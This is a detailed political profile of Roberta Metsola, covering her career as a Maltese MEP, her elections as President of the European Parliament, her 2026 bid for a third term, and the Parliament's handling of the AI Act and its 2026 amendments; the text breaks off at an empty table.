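# Roberta Metsola: from Maltese MEP to President of the European Parliament

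## Legal training, diplomatic posts and work as an MEP, 2003 to 2021

Roberta Metsola, born in Malta in 1979, is a lawyer and centre-right politician who has been President of the European Parliament since January 2022. Before that, she spent about eight years as a diplomat and legal adviser in Brussels and almost nine as an MEP. Most of her work was in justice and home affairs, which covers borders, asylum, policing and the rule of law.

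The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union. It amends and adopts most EU laws jointly with the Council, which consists of ministers from the member governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes these laws. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in political groups that cross national lines. The largest is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), to which Metsola belongs through Malta's Nationalist Party. For each text, a committee names a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and leads the negotiations on it. Each group also has a coordinator who organises its members on the committee. The full chamber, called the plenary, then votes. Some reports concern draft laws, while others, called own-initiative reports, have no legal force and press the Commission to act. The President, whom MEPs elect for two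 and a half years at a time, presides over debates and represents the institution. According to European Movement Ireland's *Roberta Metsola European Parliament President*, the President also chairs the Bureau, which runs the administration and includes the 14 Vice-Presidents, and the Conference of Presidents, which is made up of the group leaders.

### From student politics to Brussels

Metsola studied law at the University of Malta from 1997 to 2003 and took a postgraduate diploma in European studies at the College of Europe in Bruges in 2004. While a student, she was vice-chair of the European Democrat Students, the EPP's student branch, from 2000 and its secretary general from 2002. At 23 she became one of two vice-presidents of the Youth Convention on the Future of Europe. She campaigned for a Yes vote in Malta's 2003 referendum on EU membership. Her official biography at Bloomberg Philanthropies,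 *Roberta Metsola*, traces her early start in politics to that campaign.

The Yes side won, Malta joined in May 2004, and the prime minister, Lawrence Gonzi, encouraged her to stand in the country's first European election that June. Malta votes by single transferable vote. Voters rank individual candidates, anyone who reaches a set quota wins a seat, and surplus votes and the votes of eliminated candidates pass to the next name on each ballot. Candidates of the same party therefore compete with one another. Standing as Roberta Tedesco Triccas, she finished fourth of the eight Nationalists, as Lovin Malta's *Who Is Roberta Metsola, The Mother Of Four* recounts, and the party won two seats. She stood again in 2009, and voters kept the same two Nationalists, Simon Busuttil and David Casa. She later put part of the blame on "the importance of the alphabet in our electoral system", since her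 surname came below Casa's. (Lovin Malta published the profile in a series that the Parliament part-funded, and its tone is warm.)

Between the two campaigns, in October 2004, she became a diplomat at Malta's Permanent Representation in Brussels, in effect the country's embassy to the EU, under Richard Cachia Caruana. Attachés there negotiate draft laws with their counterparts from other governments before the texts reach ministers. She handled legal and judicial cooperation, which includes how courts in one member state treat decisions made in another, and also headed the justice and home affairs unit. She took part for Malta in the negotiations on the Lisbon Treaty, which widened the Parliament's powers over this area of law, and worked on setting up the European Asylum Support Office, an EU agency based in Malta. Any credit for the results belongs to Malta's delegation as a whole, but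 the job taught her how governments negotiate in the Council.

She next worked as legal adviser to Catherine Ashton, then the EU's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, from 2012 to April 2013. According to *Roberta Metsola*, the official biography from her own EPP Group, she was at the Permanent Representation until 2012, then joined Ashton's team and left it to take a vacant seat in the Parliament. She took that seat in April 2013, so the advisory post cannot have lasted into 2014, as some accounts state.

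### The casual election of 24 April 2013

Metsola's seat in the European Parliament had been Simon Busuttil's. He was elected to Malta's parliament on 10 March 2013 and took the oath there on 6 April, according to the Parliament of Malta's *Hon. Simon Busuttil MP*. Two Labour MEPs, Louis Grech and Edward Scicluna, left for national politics at the same time.

Malta fills such vacancies by casual election, for which nobody votes again. Officials return to the ballots that elected the departing member and see whom those voters ranked next. All candidates start from zero and need half of the departing member's votes, as The Malta Independent's *Casual elections to replace Miriam Dalli in EP* (2020) explained when another seat fell vacant. Four Nationalists put their names forward for Busuttil's. MaltaToday's *Malta gets its first three female MEPs* followed the count in the hall at Naxxar:

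| Candidate | First count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta Metsola | 13,194 | Won with about 23,000 |
| Rudolph Cini | 9,868 | Not elected |
| Vince Farrugia | 8,782 | Eliminated |
| Alan Deidun | 7,930 | Eliminated |

The four figures add up to 39,774 ballots. Busuttil had won 68,782 first preferences in 2009, but his surplus above the quota had presumably passed to other candidates at the time. Metsola began with a third of the ballots and a clear lead, but was well short of the half she needed, a little under 19,900. The elimination of Deidun and Farrugia released 16,712 ballots to the next preferences marked on them. Close to 10,000 of these must have gone to Metsola, since she finished with about 23,000.

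Metsola's failed 2009 campaign won her a seat in the Parliament four years later, through the votes of people who had ranked her behind Busuttil. Marlene Mizzi and Claudette Abela Baldacchino won the two Labour seats the same day, and the three became the first women to represent Malta there. Metsola told reporters that she would leave for Brussels the next day to see which committees she could join, and named immigration and security as subjects to work on.

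She won her later terms in ordinary elections. In 2014 she took over 32,000 first-count votes, the most of any Nationalist and the second most in the country. In 2019 she won 38,206 votes and a seat on the first count, according to the University of Malta's *MEP Elections 2019*, while her party lost one of its three seats. In 2024, when she was already President, her 87,473 first preferences broke Busuttil's record. That was more than twice the estimated quota of 38,500 reported in The Malta Independent's *Roberta Metsola smashes Simon Busuttil's vote record with 81,130 votes* (2024). Most of her surplus went to Casa, who kept his seat despite winning fewer than 4,000 first preferences.

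### The border guard regulation

She joined the Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE), which deals with justice and home affairs, and was the EPP's coordinator there from January 2017 to 2020. She was also a vice-chair of the petitions committee from 2014 and sat on the inquiry into the Panama Papers, the leaked files on offshore companies. In 2016 she co-wrote a non-binding report on the migration crisis. Her largest piece of legislation was the European Border and Coast Guard Regulation of 2019, for which she was rapporteur.

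The Commission had proposed the reform in 2018 to give Frontex, the EU's border agency, a standing corps. Frontex then had about 1,300 officers deployed at any time, on short missions, according to DW's *The EU's first permanent border security corps* (2019). A briefing published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, gives the timetable. On 12 February 2019 the Parliament confirmed LIBE's decision to open negotiations with the Council based on the committee's report. By 1 April the committee and the member states' ambassadors had both confirmed a provisional deal. Seven weeks was quick for a law of this size, with European elections due that May.

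The deal provided for a corps of up to 10,000 by 2027. It would combine the agency's own employees, officers whom member states must second to it, and a reserve for rapid border interventions. The agency also gained new powers over the removal of people with no right to stay, and more room to cooperate with non-EU countries. CDE Almería's *10000 EU border guards to reinforce external borders* quotes Metsola defending the plan as part of a balance in which "you have to be fair with those who deserve protection". The plenary approved her report on 17 April by 403 votes to 162, with 44 abstentions, after a debate that Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses reform aimed at providing European Border and Coast Guard* called "quite heated at times". Final adoption followed in November.

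Metsola steered the text through committee and plenary in a single winter and spring and held a comfortable majority together, but the Commission had proposed it and the governments wanted it. She made no progress where governments disagreed. She had also called for landing places in safe countries outside the EU, where officials would process asylum claims before member states shared out the people who qualified. That idea stalled because governments could not agree on how to share them out.

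### The Bulgarian amendments

In the autumn of 2020 the Parliament prepared a resolution on the rule of law in Bulgaria, where protesters had spent months demanding the resignation of the prime minister, Boyko Borissov, whose party belonged to the EPP. Metsola tabled amendments on the group's behalf that would have removed references to findings of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They would also have removed passages on the misuse of EU funds and on corruption allegations involving Borissov. Further amendments alleged that a gambling boss was financing the protests.

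MaltaToday's *Metsola takes flak from Bulgarian critics in Twitter storm* reported that Bulgarian critics accused her of trying to water down the text and that some sent her threats. Protesters called her "Mrs Mafia". In Malta, critics accused her of double standards because the government under scrutiny came from her own political family. After a car bomb killed the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, Metsola had attacked Malta's Labour government in Strasbourg and described the European Parliament as the country's "last bastion of hope". When opponents then called her disloyal, she had replied that defending crime and corruption would be the real betrayal of Malta.

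Her clearest response was to withdraw the amendments about the gambling boss before the vote. The plenary rejected the rest. Socialists, liberals and Greens also voted down a proposal to name Bulgaria's president, Rumen Radev, beside Borissov in the passage on high-level corruption, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *European Parliament rejects amendments to rule of law resolution on Bulgaria* (2020). On 8 October the Parliament adopted the resolution by 358 votes to 277, with 56 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Resolution on the rule of law and fundamental rights in Bulgaria* (2020).

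Metsola signed the amendments as a coordinator for the EPP group, so their wording does not necessarily reflect her private view of Borissov. But she did put her name to them, and she voted with the EPP more than 90% of the time in that parliamentary term. The episode is the best evidence from these years of what she would do when the group's interest conflicted with her own record on the rule of law.

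### Lawsuits against journalists

The 2021 report on abusive lawsuits drew on the Maltese side of that record. Such lawsuits are known as SLAPPs, or "strategic lawsuits against public participation". A rich or powerful plaintiff brings them to exhaust a critic with costs and stress, whatever their legal merits. Caruana Galizia had more than 40 such defamation suits pending against her when she died, according to The Shift News' *MEP Roberta Metsola vows European Parliament will not stop* (2021).

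Metsola wrote the report for LIBE with Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat from the legal affairs committee. Lovin Malta's *EU SLAPP Laws Will Send Chilling Message To Criminals Across The Globe* reported that they asked the Commission to propose a directive, which member states must write into their own law, and that they wanted it to cover purely domestic suits as well as cross-border ones. Domestic coverage mattered because the directive would otherwise not apply when a local politician or businessman sued a local reporter.

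The two committees backed the draft by 63 votes to 9, with 10 abstentions. Most of the opposition came from the far right and from members without a group, according to MaltaToday's *Metsola draft on European anti-SLAPP law heads for November vote*. On 11 November 2021 the plenary adopted it by 444 votes to 48, with 75 abstentions, a wider margin than for the border guard law. In a European Parliament press release (2021), Metsola said the report "should serve as a blueprint to protect journalists".

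The own-initiative report changed no law by itself. The Commission had already opened a public consultation in October and planned to present a draft directive in the second quarter of 2022. The EU adopted a directive in 2024, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, not the domestic cases the rapporteurs had also wanted to include.

### Amendments on artificial intelligence

In 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, Metsola tabled amendments to three LIBE texts on AI, which give a fair idea of her views. There is no sign that she was ever rapporteur on an AI or digital file. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists the chair and four vice-chairs of the special committee on AI that the Parliament set up in 2020, and she is not among them.

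The longest set of amendments concerns AI in policing and the courts. It appears in *27 Amendments of Roberta METSOLA related to 2020/2016(INI)* (2020) on Parltrack, an independent database of the Parliament's documents. The draft resolution called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until its technical standards fully respected fundamental rights. Metsola proposed instead that police could use the systems for "clearly warranted purposes", subject to conditions on accuracy, data storage, security and accountability. She added that forces already used them successfully to identify victims of trafficking and child abuse. She also proposed replacing a ban on applications that would lead to mass surveillance with "high thresholds" and transparency, and deleting a paragraph on the imbalance of power between those who develop or use AI and those subject to it.

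She did favour a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. A new paragraph backed the call for one by the Commission's expert group and condemned large-scale "citizen scoring" by public authorities. Other additions included requests for extra safeguards for minors and for training to make police and judges aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Some of this was joint work, as Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Maria WALSH related to 2020/2016(INI)* (2020) also lists at least two of the amendments under the name of Metsola's Irish EPP colleague Maria Walsh. The report's rapporteur was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist. Parliament adopted it on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Metsola lost on the most disputed question,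 as the final text still called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, except to identify victims of crime.

The two shorter sets are less contentious. In Parltrack's *13 Amendments of Roberta METSOLA related to 2020/2012(INL)*, on the ethics of AI, she favoured "a binding EU-wide approach to avoid fragmentation", a voluntary label for AI products, and up-to-date AI tools for the EU's police and border agencies. In Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Roberta METSOLA related to 2020/2017(INI)* (2020), on education and media, she sought stronger protection for children's data and asked the Commission to assess how AI might help to spread disinformation. Across the three sets, she wanted common European rules and was wary of outright bans, especially on police use of AI.

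### First Vice-President

In 2020 Metsola considered running for the leadership of the Nationalist Party but stood aside for Bernard Grech. Soon afterwards, Mairead McGuinness, the Irish First Vice-President of the Parliament, left to join the Commission, and the EPP nominated Metsola to replace her. MEPs elected her on 12 November 2020. She was the first Maltese member to become a vice-president.

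The post gave her a seat in the Bureau and made her responsible for the Parliament's relations with national parliaments. She also oversaw its part in the dialogue with churches and with philosophical and non-confessional organisations that Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires. Neither field carried much legislative weight, and she continued to work as an MEP; the report on abusive lawsuits dates from this period. Her duty to stand in for the President mattered more in the end. When David Sassoli died in office on 11 January 2022, Metsola became acting President, a week before MEPs elected her to the post.

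## Election as President in 2022 and 2024, and the bid for a third term

Metsola won the presidency by large margins in January 2022 and July 2024. On 7 December 2026 she entered the race for a third term, which would keep her in office until 2029. The president has considerable control over how the Parliament works but very little over the content of its laws.

### What the President can and cannot do

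Rule 22 of the rules of procedure sets out the President's duties. In the edition that the European Parliament (2021) published a few months before Metsola took office, the President opens and closes sittings, calls on speakers, keeps order, puts matters to the vote and announces the results. The President also rules on whether amendments are admissible, which can determine whether MEPs vote on an idea at all. While in the chair, she may speak in a debate only to sum up or to call someone to order. To argue a case, she must give up the chair until the debate is over.

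Metsola's voting power differs between the two bodies she chairs. In the Bureau, the President's vote breaks a tie. The Conference of Presidents, which draws up the plenary's agenda, tries to reach consensus. If it can't, each group leader's vote is weighted by the number of MEPs in the group. The President doesn't lead a group, so she has no block of votes there.

The President signs laws alongside the Council's representative after the Parliament and the Council have adopted them, as Metsola did with the AI Act in 2024. Her signature also completes the adoption of the EU's annual budget. In both cases the two institutions have already agreed on the content, and she has no veto. She addresses the European Council, the summit of heads of state and government, at the start of its meetings, but takes no part in its decisions. She cannot propose laws, as the Commission does, or draft the Parliament's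 amendments, as rapporteurs and committees do, so she has to persuade them if she wants to change a law.

### How MEPs choose a President

Each five-year Parliament has two presidential terms. A political group or a twentieth of all members can nominate a candidate, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). A twentieth is 36 of the 720 MEPs.

The vote is secret, and the winner needs an absolute majority of the votes cast. Under the 2019 edition of the rules, only ballot papers that name a nominated candidate count as votes cast (European Parliament, 2019), so blank papers, spoilt papers and absences all reduce the number needed to win. If all 720 members cast valid votes, a candidate needs 361. If 100 of them stay away or hand in blank papers, 311 are enough.

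MEPs elect the President in up to four ballots. Under the rules published by the European Parliament (2023), if nobody has a majority after three ballots, only the top two candidates go through to the fourth. If they tie, the older candidate wins. A group can therefore reduce the winner's majority by withholding its support, but it cannot keep the post vacant.

No group comes near a majority alone, so the larger ones usually agree on a candidate beforehand and share out the other roles at the same time. These include the 14 vice-presidents and the quaestors, who are MEPs responsible for members' financial and administrative affairs. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) noted that the groups try to make the Bureau reflect their relative size, taking into account who has won the presidency.

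### The vote of 18 January 2022

The EPP picked Metsola as its candidate for President in November 2021, ahead of the Dutch MEP Esther de Lange. In December, Sassoli said that he would not stand again. He died shortly before his term was due to end, and Metsola became acting President.

The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe group had agreed in 2019 that a Socialist would preside for the first half of the term and a member of the EPP for the second. Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euractiv's *European Parliament Elects First Woman President In Twenty Years* that they renewed the pact for the midterm with a list of ten policy priorities. A fourth candidate, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, withdrew at the last minute after his group reached an understanding with others on vice-presidents and quaestors. The Greens, who had no part in the agreement, complained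 that the big groups had served their own interests at the expense of the small ones.

MEPs voted remotely because of the pandemic. Metsola won on the first ballot with 458 of the 690 votes, according to the European Parliament (2022). Alice Bah Kuhnke, a Swedish Green, received 101 and Sira Rego, a Spanish member of The Left, received 57. The remaining 74 ballots were blank or invalid. Metsola, who turned 43 that day, became the youngest President the Parliament had elected, the first from Malta and the third woman, after Simone Veil and Nicole Fontaine.

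The main objection to her concerned abortion. Malta then banned it in all circumstances, and a protocol to its accession treaty shields its abortion law from EU law. As an MEP, Metsola had voted against Parliament texts that supported access to abortion. Sources in the Parliament told Bertuzzi that a significant minority of progressive members did not vote for her because of this. The totals fit that account, since Bah Kuhnke and Rego together won 158 votes, while their two groups had only about 110 members. Most Socialists still kept to the deal.

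Metsola replied that as President she would represent the Parliament's position on abortion, not her own. The day after her election, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the plenary that the EU should add a right to abortion to its Charter of Fundamental Rights. In July 2022 MEPs called for the same by 324 votes to 155. The Charter has not changed, because amending it would require the agreement of every member government. Metsola's answer was the only one compatible with the office, but it gave members who had voted against her over her record as an MEP no reason to think that her views had changed.

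### Re-election in July 2024

After the European elections of June 2024, Metsola was for a time the only candidate for President. MEPs can elect a sole candidate by acclamation, without a ballot, unless groups representing at least a fifth of the members request a secret vote (Eunews, 2024). The Left later nominated Irene Montero, a former Spanish equality minister. Agence Europe's *Re-elected President of European Parliament, Roberta Metsola defends vision* called her candidacy "largely symbolic".

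On 16 July 2024 Metsola won by 562 votes to 61, again on the first ballot. The table compares the count published by the European Parliament (2024) with the 2022 count, with shares calculated from the totals.

| | January 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Metsola | 458 | 562 |
| Votes for other candidates | 158 | 61 |
| Blank or invalid | 74 | 76 |
| Majority needed | 309 | 312 |
| Metsola's share of valid votes | 74.4% | 90.2% |
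| Metsola's share of all seats | 65.0% of 705 | 78.1% of 720 |

Metsola was re-elected in 2024 with 562 of the 623 valid votes, the 90% that accounts of her re-election often give. Another 76 members cast blank or invalid ballots and 21 did not vote, so she had the support of a little under four in five of all MEPs. Her 562 votes would have been far more than enough to win even if every member had cast a valid vote.

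Metsola's support in the 2024 vote went well beyond the coalition behind her. The EPP, the S&D and Renew had 401 seats between them that July, so at least 161 of her votes came from other groups or from members without one. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say how many came from the Greens and how many from the right. Her only opponent was from The Left, which made her the natural choice for nearly everyone else, so the result overstates her personal following.

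### Kyiv and Israel

Metsola's best-known act as President was her trip to Kyiv on 1 April 2022, five weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. She spoke in Ukraine's parliament and was the first head of an EU institution to visit since the invasion began. The trip was her own initiative, but the policy she took to Kyiv was one Parliament had adopted on 1 March, when MEPs voted by 637 to 13 for a resolution asking the EU to work towards making Ukraine a candidate for membership. The decision was up to the EU's governments, which granted candidate status that June.

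Metsola visited Israel with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 13 October 2023, six days after the Hamas attacks, and the trip divided opinion. Critics accused her of judging Israel's conduct in Gaza more gently than Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to EUalive's *Metsola bids for a historic third term as Parliament’s centrist pact frays* (2026). Since then she has repeatedly called for a ceasefire, more aid, the release of the hostages and a two-state solution.

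People received the two trips differently partly because of their timing. In Kyiv she spoke for a Parliament that had voted almost unanimously a month earlier. She arrived in Israel before MEPs had taken a position on the new war. Their first resolution, adopted on 19 October, condemned the Hamas attacks and called for a humanitarian pause. A President who travels before Parliament has taken a position must decide for herself what to emphasise, and she receives the criticism for that choice.

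### The Qatar scandal and the ethics rules

On 9 December 2022 Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili, a Greek Socialist and one of the Parliament's Vice-Presidents, along with a former MEP and several others. Investigators suspected that Qatar, and later Morocco, had paid people in and around the Parliament to influence its decisions. They seized about €1.5 million in cash. Kaili and both governments denied the allegations.

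Metsola immediately suspended the tasks she had delegated to Kaili and flew back from Malta to attend the search of a Belgian MEP's home, because Belgium's constitution requires the head of the assembly to be there. She could not dismiss Kaili as Vice-President herself, because that required a proposal from the Conference of Presidents and a two-thirds majority in the plenary. The plenary removed Kaili on 13 December by 625 votes to 1.

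She then drew up a list of 14 reforms, which the group leaders endorsed in February 2023. The Bureau adopted some of them, such as a six-month ban on former MEPs lobbying the Parliament. Others needed a change to the rules of procedure, which MEPs approved that September by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions. Since then members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and with diplomats from non-EU countries, declare their assets at the start and end of each term, and give more detail about outside income and possible conflicts of interest.

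The reforms made more information public, but the Parliament still enforces its own rules. A committee of MEPs examines suspected breaches of the code of conduct and advises the President, who decides on any penalty. The President is reportedly exempt from one of the conflict-of-interest declarations. This is an awkward gap because the President judges other members, but the exemption applies to the office and is not evidence that Metsola has a conflict.

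### The bid for a third term

By August 2026 the EPP was planning on another term for Metsola. The Socialists said they were owed the post under an informal agreement among the centrist groups, according to Euronews' *Metsola's re-election drive puts Socialists under pressure* (2026).

The Socialists' claim to the Parliament's presidency goes back to June 2024, when they, the EPP and the liberals divided up the EU's top jobs. Von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president, the Portuguese Socialist António Costa became president of the European Council and the Estonian liberal Kaja Kallas became foreign policy chief. By tradition the EPP and the Socialists each preside over the Parliament for half of its five-year term, and the EPP has had the first half. But the deal's wording on the Parliament's presidency refers only to a "balanced distribution" of top positions and does not promise the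 Socialists the post. EUalive describes the wording as deliberately ambiguous.

For about two weeks in November, the S&D and Renew negotiated with the EPP over the midterm appointments. Jian Oren (2026) reported in *EPP's alliance with far-right groups deepens divisions in European Parliament* that they offered to back a package including another term for Metsola if the EPP guaranteed not to build majorities with far-right groups in the second half of the parliamentary term. On 24 November, EPP leader Manfred Weber said that his group would not limit itself to those two partners.

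The next day the EPP won a vote on environmental rules with the help of groups to its right, including the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Patriots for Europe. Oren says the disputed text was an amendment calling for a review of the Habitats and Birds Directives, two of the EU's main nature protection laws. The S&D and Renew suspended the talks the same day, as Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) also reported. On 26 November Metsola argued that the Parliament gets better results when the centrist groups work together, but she did not control whether they would, because Weber negotiates for the EPP.

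Metsola formalised her candidacy on 7 December, the last day for entries within the EPP. Sources close to her told the Lusa news agency that she had decided after weeks of consultations with different groups, according to Diário de Notícias' *Metsola formaliza recandidatura à presidência do Parlamento Europeu*. The EPP was due to choose its candidate on 9 December, with no challenger expected, and MEPs are to vote on 19 January 2027. No other group had named a rival. No President has served three terms in a row since direct elections began in 1979, and before Metsola only Martin Schulz, a German Socialist, had won two.

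The talks had little time left because the last Conference of Presidents of the year was set for 8 December. One proposal under discussion was a written list of policy areas in which the EPP would do without far-right votes. Renew said its support depended on a written agreement, while a Socialist official told reporters that the S&D was "considering a scenario of no deal".

Even then, the arithmetic favours Metsola. Based on group sizes in July 2024, the EPP and the three groups to its right have 375 seats, more than half the seats in Parliament. Antonio Tajani, whose Forza Italia party belongs to the EPP, has suggested a different alliance of the EPP, the liberals and the ECR, which together have 343 seats. That is 18 short of a majority of all members, but it would be enough if 35 MEPs stayed away or cast blank votes, and 97 did so in 2024.

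Tajani himself won the presidency with much the same combination in January 2017, after a pact between the EPP and the Socialists had broken down. He beat the Socialist Gianni Pittella by 351 votes to 282 on the fourth and final ballot. A similar contest would probably still return Metsola, but with a far smaller majority than in 2024 and with obligations to the right. EUalive expects such an outcome to make it easier for the Commission's plans on climate, migration and deregulation to pass, and to make the Parliament a weaker check on them.

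## The AI Act and other digital laws during her presidency

Metsola was President when the Parliament adopted the AI Act in 2024 and when it postponed some of the Act's main duties two years later. Other people drafted and negotiated both laws. Her role was mostly to speak about them in public, and she sounded much less sure of the AI Act a few months after signing it.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

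The Act sets duties according to the harm an AI system could do. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal, but providers must assess and reduce the risks, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the system. A lighter tier of rules requires openness, such as labelling deepfakes. Other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties.

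An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, border management or deciding who gets a public service. The two groups have different deadlines, which became important in 2026.

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. The Parliament and the Council added this chapter to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of these models must respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

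### From proposal to law, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Metsola was Parliament's First Vice-President. The internal market committee and LIBE, her own committee, shared the work on it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE.

The two committees approved their draft in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. On 14 June, the plenary adopted the Parliament's negotiating position, ahead of a later vote on the final law. Malta Business Weekly's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, a reprint of the Parliament's press release, gives the result as 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

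The most disputed point was real-time biometric identification, in which cameras pick out individuals in a crowd as they pass. The Parliament's text banned it. This divided the EPP in the week before the vote, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ban also contradicted Metsola's position in 2020, when she proposed letting the police use facial recognition under certain conditions. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the ban but criticised MEPs for not banning AI systems in migration control.

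Metsola presented the result at a press conference with both rapporteurs; EFDPO's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) lists the recording. She said the Act would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come", as quoted in IR Impact's *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation*. She called for clear limits on AI, but also said that legislators should seize the opportunities of innovation and not fear the future. Tudorache was more cautious about Europe's reach, saying that the "Brussels effect", by which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules, would not be enough for AI and that democracies would have to work together.

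Talks with the Council and the Commission began that same evening. Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and made the Act its top digital priority. The negotiators had a deal by 9 December 2023. Von der Leyen (2023) called it "a historic moment" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*. Benifei and Tudorache had led the talks for the Parliament, whose President has no formal role in such negotiations.

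The rapporteurs kept most of the Parliament's structure but gave ground on policing:

| Subject | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time biometric identification | Ban | Ban, with narrow exceptions for the police |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in workplaces, schools and law enforcement | Ban in workplaces and schools |
| Predictive policing | Ban on systems that use profiling and location data | Ban on systems that rely solely on profiling or personal characteristics |
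| General-purpose models | Providers assess risks and register models before release | Transparency duties for all, risk duties for the most powerful |

The exceptions allow police to use real-time identification for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They need prior authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, and must limit the search in time and place. These rules are fairly close to what Metsola had asked for in 2020, but there is no evidence that she brought them about. The governments wanted leeway for their police forces, and the rapporteurs conceded it to get a deal.

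The plenary approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Metsola said the law would make Europe a world leader in digital innovation based on democratic values, according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). She said she was "proud" of an act that combines leadership, innovation and respect for fundamental rights, according to ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024). Benifei said the final text reflected many of the Parliament's priorities, which he thought was unusual. Tudorache called the act a starting point and said the work of putting it into practice lay ahead.

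Some groups disputed that the Act had reconciled innovation with rights. Amnesty International said the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights. Business Europe, an employers' federation, called for more support for innovative companies and easier access to capital.

Lawyers and linguists then checked the text in all the EU's languages, and the Council approved it in May. Metsola's only formal act in the law's adoption was to sign it. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, dates the Act to 13 June 2024. The EU published it on 12 July and it entered into force on 1 August, though most of its duties were to apply later. The bans applied first, from February 2025, followed by the rules for general-purpose models that August.

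The Parliament passed several other digital laws under Metsola. In July 2022 it adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to address illegal content and the risks their services create, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power. The Data Governance Act of 2022 and the Data Act of 2023 govern access to data and how organisations share it. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for connected products. Rapporteurs led the work on these laws too, including the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose on the Digital Services Act and Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP, on the Digital Markets Act.

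### Doubts in Madrid

On 31 October 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force, Metsola told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out" on whether the EU had found the right balance. Schickler reported the speech for Euronews in *‘Era of government stability is over,’ says EU Parliament President*. Metsola asked whether anyone could regulate a technology that was still growing and would take over so much of people's lives. She worried that Europe might have the world's first AI law and find that it stifled innovation and creativity. She also wanted the EU to "stop and take stock" of its legislation more generally.

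Two weeks earlier, her own cabinet had taken the opposite line in a speech it drafted for Vice-President Nicolae Ştefănuţă to give on her behalf in Geneva on 16 October. The draft, which the Inter-Parliamentary Union published as the European Parliament's *Harnessing Science, Technology, and Innovation for a Peaceful and Sustainable Future* (2024), said the AI Act "strikes the right balance between innovation and safety". Metsola did not speak these words herself, and staff often reuse an institution's standard phrases in such drafts. But the draft gives the Parliament's official line at the time, and she departed from it in Madrid.

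Some of what Metsola said in Madrid was similar to her earlier statements. She had been wary of outright bans in 2020, and in June 2023 she spoke of opportunities as well as limits. When she signed the La Hulpe Declaration on social policy in April 2024, she tied the EU's future to competitiveness and to productivity based on innovation, skills and fairness, according to the European Parliament. She did not call in Madrid for the AI Act to be repealed.

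In 2023 she had treated Europe's lead in AI legislation as an achievement in itself, and in March 2024 she had said that the law would help innovation. In the Madrid speech she doubted both claims, which was more than a change of emphasis. She still wanted innovation within limits, but she was no longer confident that this law would provide it.

She cannot have based that doubt on experience of the Act, because not even its bans applied yet. But the political climate had changed. Growth was weak, Europe was falling behind the United States, and the June 2024 elections had strengthened parties to the right of the EPP. She was also speaking to bankers, who had their own complaints about EU rules. In June 2023 and March 2024, she was announcing Parliament's decisions, and it would have been odd for its President to question them on the day. Her statements then may therefore overstate her confidence.

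EU leaders soon took a similar position, calling at a meeting in Budapest on 8 November 2024 for a "simplification revolution" to reduce the regulatory burden on companies (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). From February 2025 the Commission responded with a series of "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several existing laws at once. Many governments and much of Metsola's own political family shared the concern she had voiced, and nothing suggests that her speech prompted these steps.

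### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The internal market committee and LIBE again shared the file. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March. They reached a deal on 7 May.

The plenary approved the amending law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). About 65% of the members who took part voted in favour, compared with 85% for the original AI Act in March 2024. Opposition was only slightly higher than in 2024, but more than a quarter abstained. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, a little over seven months after the law was proposed, whereas the original act had taken more than three years.

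The main effect was to move deadlines:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
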